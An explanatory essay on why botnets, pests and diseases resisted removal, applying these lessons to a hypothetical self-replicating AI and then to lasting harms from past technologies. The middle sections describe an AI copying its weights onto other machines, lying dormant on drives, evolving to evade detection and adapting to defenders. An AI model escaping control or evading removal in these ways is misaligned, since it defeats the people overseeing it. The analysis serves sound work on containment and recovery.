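Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, about a third of machines still lacked the patch. The worm also switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, which made it harder to remove.

Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 newly generated web addresses. The operators needed to register only one of them to send new instructions, so defenders had to block them all. A coalition of companies and researchers did this almost every day. After the coalition failed twice in March 2009, the operators updated part of the botnet to use 50,000 addresses a day, and they later used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people. But they lost control of most of the machines and eventually abandoned the botnet.

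The defenders had directed many of the addresses to their own servers, a technique called sinkholing, and logged the infected machines that made contact. Asghari and colleagues used the logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a median of 37 per cent a year. The decline was 23 per cent in slow countries and more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

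Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centres to help internet providers warn infected customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the speed of cleanup. They could have missed a modest effect because so few countries ran such centres, and some providers may have ignored a botnet that no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that warned their customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

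Unlicensed software made a much clearer difference. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, and Conficker infections peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy rates as in countries with low rates, after adjusting for the countries' general level of computer development. In many countries, people replaced old versions of Windows faster than Conficker disappeared, so the infected machines seem to have belonged disproportionately to people who rarely upgraded.

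Conficker was shrinking, but Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, has held steady without anyone running it. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that stopped the malware and replaced it. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study. They saw no new commands or new versions of the malware, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. Mozi can spread without a central server because each infected device can pass on a copy.

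Half of Mozi infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, and the average was about two days. If those figures are right, keeping the total number of infections steady takes about 6,000 new ones a day, including reinfections of devices that have just lost the malware. People also keep connecting vulnerable equipment. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani provider jumped from 4 to 1,014, and Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had added old devices to the network.

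The same operator ran Sality, a Windows botnet, for 23 years. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) explains that infected machines communicated directly with one another, so there was no central server to seize. *Peer Pressure* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes how CrowdStrike and its partners isolated the infected machines on 31 August 2026. Each machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. It accepted any machine that answered correctly, without checking who ran it, so CrowdStrike could remove the real entries from these lists and insert its own servers. The operator could not easily fix this weakness because Sality spread by attaching itself to files, and a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

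Malware already on the machines stays active, however. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to notify victims and help them remove it. Experience with Conficker suggests the cleanup will be slow.

Reports of Sality's size vary widely. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) gives a peak of up to a million machines and a lifetime total of 11 million internet addresses. CrowdStrike puts the number of infected machines at over 15,000. One machine can use many addresses over the years, so Kapko's figure of 11 million infected devices is probably too high.

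### When the machines are clean but the operators are free

Emotet spread through emailed Word documents, and its operators let other criminals pay to install their own malware on infected machines. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over its several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). About 1.6 million computers were infected, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Police replaced the malware on some of the servers with their own file, which infected machines would download during a routine update. The file cut those machines off from Emotet's operators but left any other malware in place.

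On 25 April police also uninstalled Emotet from the infected machines, but it was back by mid-November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reported that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing new copies of Emotet on machines TrickBot had already infected. TrickBot's operators had earlier used Emotet to reach victims, so malware that the police uninstall file did not remove may have helped Emotet return.

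Lumen's *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022) counted about 130,000 machines in the revived Emotet botnet by March 2022, less than a tenth of the earlier total. By July 2023 Emotet had gone quiet, most likely, WeLiveSecurity (2023) thought, because its operators couldn't find a good new way to infect computers. Emotet had relied on macros, small programs inside Office documents, and Microsoft had begun blocking them in files from the internet. That change may have done more lasting damage to Emotet than the police operation. Its alleged leader was still free in June 2024, when police appealed for information about him, according to The Hacker News' *Emotet*.

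Other botnet operators have also rebuilt after takedowns. Hubenko, reporting for the German broadcaster DW, calls Operation Endgame the largest police operation ever conducted against botnets. In May 2025 it took down some 300 servers and seven kinds of malware, including DanaBot, Qakbot and TrickBot (Riehle, 2025, *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*). German authorities obtained international arrest warrants for 20 people, most of them Russian nationals. DanaBot returned six months after the takedown with a new Windows variant (Daily Security Review, *DanaBot Resurfaces with New Windows Variant Six Months After Takedown*).

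Qakbot had survived an earlier operation. By August 2023, it had infected more than 700,000 computers. That month, police redirected victims' machines to a file that, according to the Justice Department, would uninstall it. TechRadar's *Malware affiliate pyramid scheme is shuttered by US feds* reports that the operation only paused Qakbot and that its leader remains free in Russia. Even when one program stays offline, criminals can switch to another. Recorded Future (2026) found high turnover after Endgame's first operations in 2024, as newer programs for getting malware onto computers expanded.

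### When anyone can use the code

Arresting a botnet's creators is of limited use once they have published its code. Mirai infected cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016 by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, and at its peak it controlled between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. One of its creators posted the source code online at the end of September. Three weeks later, attackers used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of a day. In 2017, three men pleaded guilty to creating Mirai, but by then other people were running their own versions. Restarting a device removed the malware, but a device that still had its factory password could be reinfected within minutes.

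Mirai's descendants are still active a decade later. American authorities disrupted one, Moobot, with court approval in 2024, but in August 2026 *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) described a server that held Moobot's code and records of active attacks. In July 2026, the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a network that criminals used to hide the source of their traffic. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links it to devices infected with Mirai variants.

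Aisuru, another descendant, issued more than 200,000 attack commands. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru and three other botnets, which had together infected more than three million devices (Tsvetkova, 2026, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*). One of the four was Kimwolf, a variant of Aisuru that could reach devices inside home networks. Kimwolf's spread slowed after a security company disclosed the flaw it was using, but several new botnets copied its methods and competed for the same devices (Krebs on Security, 2026).

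### Cleaning machines by court order

Police can sometimes clean machines without waiting for the owners. A hacking group backed by China had used malware called PlugX to spy on computers around the world. In September 2023, a French security company found a server that controlled it, and by July 2024 French police had taken over the infrastructure. The police and the FBI then used PlugX's own code to make it stop running and delete itself and its files, according to Courthouse News.

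The FBI first checked that the command would not interfere with anything else on the computers. The US Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and by the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025 the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. But the warrants covered only the United States. This version of PlugX also spread on USB sticks, and a command sent over the internet can't clean a stick that is unplugged.

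Cutting off operators can affect far more machines at once. In June 2026 the Dutch cybersecurity agency NCSC (2026) announced that it and the police had taken a botnet of at least 17 million devices offline by acting against 200 servers. The agency advised people to install updates and change default passwords, but it did not report that anyone had cleaned the devices. In an operation reported in November, security firms and Japan's National Police Agency disrupted a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices in over 200 countries, according to Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026).

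### What made removal last

Central command servers made it much easier to cut operators off from infected machines. With PlugX, the server also gave police a way to remove the malware. But operators who avoid arrest can rent new servers, as Emotet's did. Botnets without central servers are harder to disrupt, and Mozi kept spreading without an operator.

Legal authority to clean machines matters because many owners never do it themselves, but that authority stops at national borders. A cleaned machine can also be reinfected if it still has the original flaw. Arrests make it less likely that the same people will rebuild a botnet, but they don't clean any machines. Conficker's decline had begun before the main arrests in 2011.

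Patching seems most likely to have a lasting effect, because it closes the route by which the malware returns. The Morris worm, the piracy figures for Conficker and Emotet's later inactivity all support this, though the cases differ in too many ways to prove it. Asghari and colleagues recommend installing security updates automatically, including on unlicensed copies of Windows. Automatic updates would not help with a cheap camera whose manufacturer has stopped issuing them, so somebody has to replace the camera.

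AI may make patching less effective, because a worm could use a language model to find a new way into each machine. The known examples of such worms come mainly from laboratories, but criminals already seem to have used AI to help write self-spreading malware. In September 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, a public library of code, by stealing programmers' credentials and publishing infected versions of their software. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks thought its author had probably used a language model to write part of it.

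The internet has kept working even though these removals were incomplete. Some attacks caused serious disruption, but it usually lasted hours or days, and most infected machines remained usable. Botnet operators generally had a reason to keep the machines and the network working, because they could not make money otherwise. Even Mozi, which nobody controls, puts little load on the network. It accounted for about 81 per cent of the addresses from which Mohammed and colleagues recorded attempts to exploit such flaws, but only 3 per cent of the traffic.

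## What eradicating species and diseases suggests about a self-copying AI

Security teams have rarely removed every copy of a widespread worm, but people have eradicated two diseases and cleared rats, goats and cats from hundreds of islands. Those campaigns give some idea of what it would take to remove an AI that copies itself onto other people's computers, and whether people would have to remove every copy.

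### The conditions for eradication

Bomford and O'Brien (1995), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, counted a campaign as eradication only if it had a deadline for clearing an area of every wild animal for good. A campaign with no end date is really continuing control. They argued that eradication is possible only if:

- people remove animals faster than the population replaces them, at every density
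- no animals arrive from outside
- every animal that can breed is at risk

Even then, eradication is better than continued control only if people can detect the animals when very few are left, the benefits justify the cost, and the law and public opinion allow it.

The growth condition is much harder to meet than it sounds because it must hold "at every density". After hunters shoot most of a herd of feral goats, the rest have more to eat, and the herd can grow by 75 per cent a year. Hunters then have to kill about 43 per cent of the goats every year to keep the number steady, whether ten or 10,000 are left.

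### Why the last few survivors cost the most

Suppose a hunter has a one in a thousand chance each day of finding any particular goat. On an island with 1,000 goats, the hunter gets about one a day. When ten are left, the next takes about 100 days, and the last takes about 1,000. The last ten goats are 1 per cent of the herd but take nearly 40 per cent of the total hunting time.

Real campaigns can be harder than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that goats neither breed nor learn. On New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers less than 30 square kilometres, the campaign took 12 years. The surviving goats learned to avoid hunters and dogs. Plants grew back, which made hunting harder and gave the goats more food, and their birth rate doubled. According to Bomford and O'Brien, the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting, and the last five cost $10,000 each.

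By that stage the goats were doing almost no damage, so it was hard to justify spending more to kill them. But if a campaign stops early, the population soon recovers and most of the money already spent is wasted. The ecologist John Parkes warned managers aiming for eradication that "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure".

### Smallpox and rinderpest

Smallpox met the conditions unusually well. It had no animal host that could reinfect people, and most patients developed an obvious rash. Survivors were immune, and a good vaccine existed. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967, smallpox was infecting perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. Health workers increasingly searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, which took far fewer doses than vaccinating everybody.

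The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. A year later the virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. By then the WHO was offering $1,000 for reporting a new case that was confirmed. It declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still keep the virus.

Rinderpest, a cattle disease, took two attempts to eliminate from Africa. A vaccination campaign that began in 1962 cleared it from most of the affected countries, but a few infected areas remained when the campaign ended in the 1970s. Governments let vaccination lapse, and in the early 1980s the disease spread across much of the continent again. A later campaign eliminated it, and in 2011 international agencies declared rinderpest eradicated.

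### Weeds, islands and continents

Nobody could repeat the smallpox campaign hundreds of times to see how often it worked. People have done this with weeds and island pests.

| Target | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Weeds in California, infested area under 1 hectare | Almost all |
| Weeds in California, 1 to 100 hectares | About 30 per cent |
| Weeds in California, 100 to 1,000 hectares | About 25 per cent |
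| Introduced vertebrates on islands | 88 per cent |
| Well-established introduced vertebrates on a continent | None by the mid-1990s |

The weed figures come from a 2002 study by Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn, which EPPO, the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization, summarises. Nearly all of the fall in eradication success occurs once an infestation exceeds about one hectare. That area includes all the ground people have to search, even if only a few plants grow there. Many weeds leave seeds in the soil that can sprout years later, so workers have to keep returning to fields that look clean.

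Small infestations are often ones that people found early, so it is hard to tell whether speed or size matters more. EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) describes a statistical test of both factors in 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. The extent of the infestation was related to success, but reaction time was not. A quick response probably helps mainly by keeping the infested area small.

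The island figure comes from *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022), which draws on more than a century of records. American Bird Conservancy's *New Study Shows Eradicating Invasive Species from Islands Produces Global Impact* gives the total as 1,550 attempts on 998 islands. The true success rate may be somewhat lower, because people are less likely to report failures. Eradication is easier on islands partly because the sea keeps new animals out.

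How far an animal travels can matter more to an eradication campaign than how fast it breeds. Bomford and O'Brien contrast muskrats and coypus, two large rodents that people eradicated from Britain, with mink, which survived a similar campaign. The rodents breed quickly but don't spread far, whereas mink breed more slowly and travel much further. Eradication may also be short-lived on an open continent. California counted 27 successful eradications of insect pests, but 15 were of the same fruit fly.

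### How the screwworm came back

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae eat the living flesh. To eradicate it, the United States released huge numbers of sterile males from aircraft. A wild female that mates with a sterile male has no offspring.

This method avoids the usual problem with the last few survivors. Let *N* be the number of wild males, *S* the number of sterile males, and *R* the factor by which the wild population would grow each generation if every mating were fertile. If females choose at random, a share *N*/(*N* + *S*) of matings is fertile, so the number of wild males in the next generation is

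*RN* × *N*/(*N* + *S*)

If a population with a million wild males would otherwise grow fivefold each generation, releasing 9 million sterile males per generation cuts the number of wild males to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500 and 50, and then to zero. People don't have to find the last 50 because the sterile males find them.

By the same formula, the wild population shrinks only if *S* is greater than (*R* − 1)*N*, which in this example means more than four sterile males for each wild one. If a shortage of sterile flies pushes the ratio below that, the wild population grows, and the ratio falls further with every generation.

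The United States was considered free of the screwworm in 1966 (Gibbs, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, 2026), but it recorded 95,000 cases in 1972 because the fly was still breeding in Mexico and could cross the border. The United States and its neighbours then spent decades pushing the fly south through Mexico and Central America. They stopped at the narrow southern end of Panama, where regular releases of sterile flies held it for years (Insurance Journal, *Flesh-Eating Cattle Parasite Spreads Beyond Texas*, 2026). They had eradicated the screwworm from North and Central America, but across the whole western hemisphere they had only contained it.

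The barrier failed in 2023. The fly spread from Panama and Costa Rica through every country in Central America and into Mexico, where CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak* reports more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US* (Saltman, 2026) attributes the comeback to organised crime, which smuggles cattle north through the region. A lorry can carry an infested cow as far in a day or two as the flies would travel in many generations.

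The first American case came on 3 June 2026. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) released sterile flies over the site within 24 hours and moved aircraft to Texas within 72 hours, but the outbreak kept growing. Cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona had reached 128 by 12 November (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). More than 100 cases came in November alone, over half of the total since June (Charles, 2026, *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*).

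A shortage of sterile flies is hampering the response (Davies 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*). USDA has been releasing about 100 million a week. It expects a plant in Mexico to add another 100 million, and a new one in Texas to reach 300 million by late 2028. An older Mexican plant could make about 500 million a week, but it closed in the early 2010s, when the fly seemed safely confined to the south. Politics has also interfered with the response. Some ranchers want the government to stop imports of live cattle from Mexico, where more than 1,500 cases are active. Charles reports that USDA has refused.

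### How fast a self-copying AI could grow

To copy itself, an AI has to move its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, onto another computer and start running there. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested five leading models, which managed many of the separate steps but posed no credible threat of self-replication. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models still could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) described experiments in which models broke into other machines and copied themselves there.

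Whether people could remove such an AI faster than it copied itself would depend largely on hardware. A worm is a small program that runs on almost any computer, but a large AI model needs specialised chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte of memory. Holding it would take about 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, which together can draw about 9 kilowatts. A thousand copies running at once would need 13,000 chips and about as much electricity as a small town.

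That much activity leaves traces. A cloud company can see who is renting its chips and cut them off, and a business whose own chips have been hijacked will probably notice that its work has slowed down. Someone also has to pay the bills, so investigators can trace the payments.

Even so, METR saw no decisive barrier to AI agents building up a large population when it analysed this threat in 2024. It thought authorities would struggle to shut down agents spread over many small, hidden groups of machines. The hardware constraint is also weakening. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that each new generation of models brings self-replication closer to running on cheap, widely available hardware, which would make it much harder to contain.

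An AI can also travel much further than a mink, because it can send its weights to another continent in minutes or hours. By the time people know there is anything to look for, they may have to search the whole world. If the experience with weeds and muskrats applies to AI, this is the most worrying difference between an AI and the pests that people have eradicated.

### Whether people could reach every copy

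The model's weights take up a terabyte and need 13 chips to run, but they fit on a drive the size of a phone. A stored copy uses no electricity, rents no computers and sends no messages, and whoever has the drive can start it again years later. In this way it resembles a seed in the soil or a vial of smallpox in a freezer. Governments know which two laboratories are supposed to hold smallpox, but if a company had published its model's weights, nobody could list everyone who had downloaded them.

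Some owners would not want to give up their copies. Bomford and O'Brien thought that eradicating feral cats was probably impossible in places where people keep cats as pets. They also reported that recreational hunters were believed to have released goats so they could hunt them. When the US Navy tried to shoot the feral goats on San Clemente Island in California, an animal welfare group sued, and the navy was restricted to nonlethal methods, which didn't work. A government trying to delete an AI might face opposition from businesses that rely on it, users who are fond of it, criminals who profit from it and perhaps another government that wants it as a weapon.

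Police can get a court order covering machines in their own country, as they did with PlugX, but no authority can order a shutdown everywhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how copies an organisation believes it has switched off could keep running as a "shadow population" that nobody oversees.

The copies might also change. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), copies that evade detection better would outcompete the rest. This could happen without any plan, much as poisoning can leave behind the animals that avoid bait. An AI able to read about defenders' current methods could also adapt deliberately, and faster than the goats of Raoul Island did.

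A copy that rents no chips, steals no money and contacts nobody is very hard to find, but it also can't do much harm or make many more copies. Goats on Raoul Island could avoid the hunters and breed at the same time, but an AI that needs a large model's hardware might have to choose between hiding and multiplying, at least until that hardware became common.

### Detecting survivors and keeping them out

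Searching for copies of a program can be much cheaper than searching for goats. A company that makes an operating system can check hundreds of millions of machines with a single update, so finding the last copy need not cost a thousand times as much as finding the first. In that respect, an update is more like releasing sterile flies than hunting. But an update reaches only the machines whose owners install it, and the Conficker worm lasted for years on machines that nobody updated. An update also finds only copies that resemble what its designers were looking for.

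People would also have trouble knowing when they had eradicated a self-copying AI. The WHO could be confident that smallpox was gone after two years of searching without finding a case, because the disease can't persist without infecting new people, nearly all of whom would soon look ill. An AI can stop running and wait, so people could see no activity for two years and still know little about how many drives held a copy.

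An eradicated AI could return from a stored copy or from the company that trained it. If the company kept the original and didn't know why it had escaped, the next version might escape too. Even if people destroyed every copy, anyone with the same data, methods and computers could train something similar. An AI is therefore likely to keep returning, as the fruit fly has in California, rather than stay eradicated like smallpox, unless people also correct whatever allowed it to escape.

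People have the best chance of meeting the condition about growth, because for now they control most of the hardware that a large model needs. They would struggle to reach every copy, and they could hardly ever show that they had. The best chance of complete removal would be in the first hours, when the AI, like a weed covering less than a hectare, was still confined to a few machines belonging to one organisation.

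### Drastic measures against a worldwide AI

If an AI had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider measures that they would normally rule out. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, examined three:

- using the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions at high altitude to disable electronics
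- shutting down the internet worldwide
- releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI

He concluded that existing tools might not be effective. The first two would not destroy a copy stored on an unplugged drive, and they would do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect, who depend on electricity and communications for food, water and medical care.

Vermeer's AI tools come in two kinds. A hunter would track down the rogue AI and delete it, while "digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needed. Vermeer was unsure that the vermin could compete. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that a hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. People would then be releasing a second powerful AI that they might be unable to recall, soon after losing control of the first.

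Governments would also have to work out what they were fighting. In RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and finding out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. A government that blamed a foreign rival might retaliate against that rival while the AI continued to spread.

### Whether suppression would count as recovery

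People might be able to recover from a self-copying AI without eradicating every copy, by stopping the harm, repairing what matters and correcting the cause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that containment is enough for recovery to begin, although removing the AI completely would make recovery much easier.

It gives the example of a country that has disconnected its networks to contain an AI and then turned the power back on. The AI would probably stay hidden, and after some quiet weeks people would be very tempted to reconnect. Replacing all the computers and network equipment would make them almost completely confident that the AI was gone, but would cost far more.

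Pest managers often choose suppression for good reasons. Bomford and O'Brien describe an Australian nature reserve where staff seem to have removed every resident fox from 204 square kilometres to protect a rare bird. The initial baiting cost $18,000, and keeping new foxes out costs about $16,000 a year. Some foxes still get in, but the programme will have met its goal if the birds recover. The screwworm barrier also worked, keeping the fly away from a continent's cattle for decades, and when it failed, people could start again with the same method.

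Suppression is riskier with an AI for two reasons. First, unlike the screwworm held back at the barrier in Panama, an AI that was still running somewhere might look for weaknesses in the measures against it or try to steal a newer and more capable model. Second, a breakout might be impossible to reverse. If suppression carried a constant 1 per cent chance each year of a breakout that people couldn't contain, the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 37 per cent.

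However, that chance need not stay constant. A stored copy stays the same while the AI systems and software that protect everyone else improve, so an escaped model that was dangerous in one year might be fairly harmless ten years later. Suppose the yearly chance is 1 per cent for the first decade and halves with each decade after that. The chance that no such breakout ever happens is then about 82 per cent. Cheaper hardware raises the yearly chance, however, because it gives the same copy more places to run.

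Suppression could therefore be a lasting recovery if the remaining copies are too few or too weak to do serious harm, people would notice them growing in time to respond, and defences improve faster than the copies do. It also has to continue after the threat seems to be gone. African governments let rinderpest vaccination lapse when the disease had nearly gone, and the largest screwworm plant closed when the fly had not been seen for years. People who had not seen a rogue AI for 20 years would find it just as hard to keep paying to search for one.

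## Which harms from past technologies proved permanent

People have eradicated smallpox, but two laboratories still hold the virus, and nobody can bring back the people it killed. The harm from a technology can similarly be over in one respect and permanent in another. Four things may or may not be reversible:

- the use of the technology, which people may be able to stop
- its physical effects, such as pollution, which may fade or which people may be able to clean up
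- the losses already suffered
- the knowledge of how to make it

| Technology or harm | Has its use stopped? | Do the physical effects fade? | Can anyone undo the losses? | Has the knowledge gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Almost entirely | Yes, over many decades | No | No |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, in cars | Quickly in air, hardly at all in soil | No | No |
| Thalidomide | In pregnancy, almost entirely | Yes, within days | No | No, and doctors still need it |
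| PFAS | Only for a few of them | Slowly in blood, hardly at all in groundwater | No | No |
| Carbon dioxide from fuel | No | Partly, over thousands of years | No | No |
| Species extinctions | Hunting often has | Ecosystems partly adjust | No | Nobody knows how to remake the species |
| Nuclear weapons | In war, since 1945, but about 12,000 remain | Mostly over decades | No | Only small parts of it |

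Deaths are permanent, so recovery from these harms has mostly meant preventing further losses. The cases differ in how long that took and how much damage continued afterwards.

### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because the chemicals seemed inert. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

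The ozone layer recovers slowly because the chemicals that deplete it stay in the air for decades. Over Antarctica, their level has fallen only about a third of the way back from its peak around 2000. The 2022 UN assessment, summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The ozone hole can still be large in individual years. According to NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, unusual winds made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

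The treaty also has gaps, which are slowing the ozone layer's recovery but not reversing it. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would fall. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the escaping share at about 3.6 per cent and estimates that this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years. Use of these chemicals as raw materials rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). Aircraft also still carry another ozone-depleting chemical, halon 1301, to put out fires, because no effective alternative exists (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

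### Leaded petrol and thalidomide

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound improved engine performance, according to Michigan Public (2021). Doctors soon warned that it was toxic. Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol in cars, ran out of it in July 2021, according to *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021).

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began campaigning for a ban on leaded petrol in 2002, when 117 countries still used it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. It also cites studies suggesting that the lead lowered children's IQs by 5 to 10 points, which they will not regain as adults. Lead levels in the air drop soon after cars stop burning leaded petrol, but lead stays in the soil because it is an element and can't break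 down into anything safer.

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies had severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs, and many of them died. In November 1961 a doctor, Widukind Lenz, told the company he suspected the drug was causing the defects, and the company stopped selling it in West Germany within two weeks. The body clears thalidomide in days, so later pregnancies were safe if women could no longer get the drug.

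Doctors have since found that thalidomide treats a complication of leprosy and a bone marrow cancer, and they now prescribe it under strict rules. In Brazil, where leprosy is still common, a few women took it while pregnant decades after the original disaster. A useful but dangerous technology needs precautions for as long as people use it.

### Pollution that outlasts the polluter

PFAS are a family of thousands of chemicals that manufacturers use in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. They contain some of the strongest bonds in chemistry, so hardly anything in nature breaks them down. In 1975 outside scientists told 3M, a leading manufacturer, that they had found what looked like one of these chemicals in ordinary people's blood. In 2000 the company announced that it would stop making PFOS, one of the most widespread PFAS. The average level of PFOS in Americans' blood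 then fell by more than 80 per cent in under 20 years, but some manufacturers switched to other PFAS. Groundwater can also stay contaminated for generations unless somebody filters it.

Carbon dioxide is harder to deal with because the world economy runs on the fuels that produce it. The UN's climate panel estimated in 2013 that 15 to 40 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years, depending on how much they emit.

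People could in principle take it out again. Each part per million in the atmosphere amounts to about 7.8 billion tonnes of the gas. Some climate scientists have proposed a target of 350 parts per million, and the level in 2025 was about 425. Closing that gap would mean removing

(425 − 350) × 7.8 ≈ 585 billion tonnes

The real figure would be higher, because the oceans and forests would release some of the carbon they have absorbed. Even 585 billion tonnes is about 15 years of fossil-fuel emissions at the present rate. At $100 a tonne, far less than filtering the gas out of the air with machines costs today, removing that much would cost nearly $60 trillion, about half of what the world produces in a year. So this harm is physically reversible, but it may not be reversible in practice. Even if the gas were removed, a melted ice sheet would take many centuries to regrow.

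### Extinctions and nuclear weapons

North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early 19th century. Hunters learned by telegraph where the birds were nesting and sent the carcasses to market by rail. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio senate concluded that the species was too numerous to need protection. The last passenger pigeon died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

People could have saved the species by hunting less at almost any time before its final collapse, but not afterwards. In 2003 biologists tried to reverse an extinction by cloning a Pyrenean ibex from the frozen skin of the last one, but the newborn died within minutes. Companies now edit the genes of living animals to recreate some traits of extinct relatives, but this does not bring back the species.

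Countries can dismantle nuclear weapons, but they can't get rid of the knowledge of how to build them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and South Africa dismantled all six of its own. Much of the fallout from atmospheric tests has decayed. Strontium-90, one of its more dangerous components, loses half its radioactivity every 29 years, but plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to do the same.

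Even this knowledge can fade a little. In the 2000s, American engineers refurbishing old warheads found that they no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in the warheads. Most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left, and few records of the process existed. Relearning it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. A country that gave up its weapons for a few decades might need some time to rebuild them, but it would already know that they work.

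### What decided the outcome

The time between an early warning and effective action ranged from days to more than a century. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear warning about asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust causes cancer, to 1898.

| Harm | Early warning | Effective action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | November 1961 | November 1961, withdrawal in West Germany | Under two weeks |
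| CFCs | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years |
| PFOS | 1975 | 2000, 3M announces withdrawal | 25 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | 2021, last country stops | Nearly a century |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1999, European Union agrees a ban | 101 years |
| Carbon dioxide | 1965, report to the US president | None sufficient so far | More than 60 years |

The birth defects caused by thalidomide appeared within months and were so unusual that doctors could trace them to the drug, though it had by then been on sale for four years. Asbestos cancers usually appear decades after people breathe in the dust. The European Environment Agency describes the result as "'pipelines' of unstoppable consequences", because people go on falling ill long after the exposure ends.

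How long a substance lasts determines how much people gain by stopping its use. A molecule of CFC-12, one of the main CFCs, lasts about 100 years on average. If all emissions ended today, about 60 per cent of the CFC-12 now in the air would still be there in 50 years. Acting ten years late on such a chemical adds a large amount that will remain for decades, whereas a drug that the body clears in days leaves almost nothing behind.

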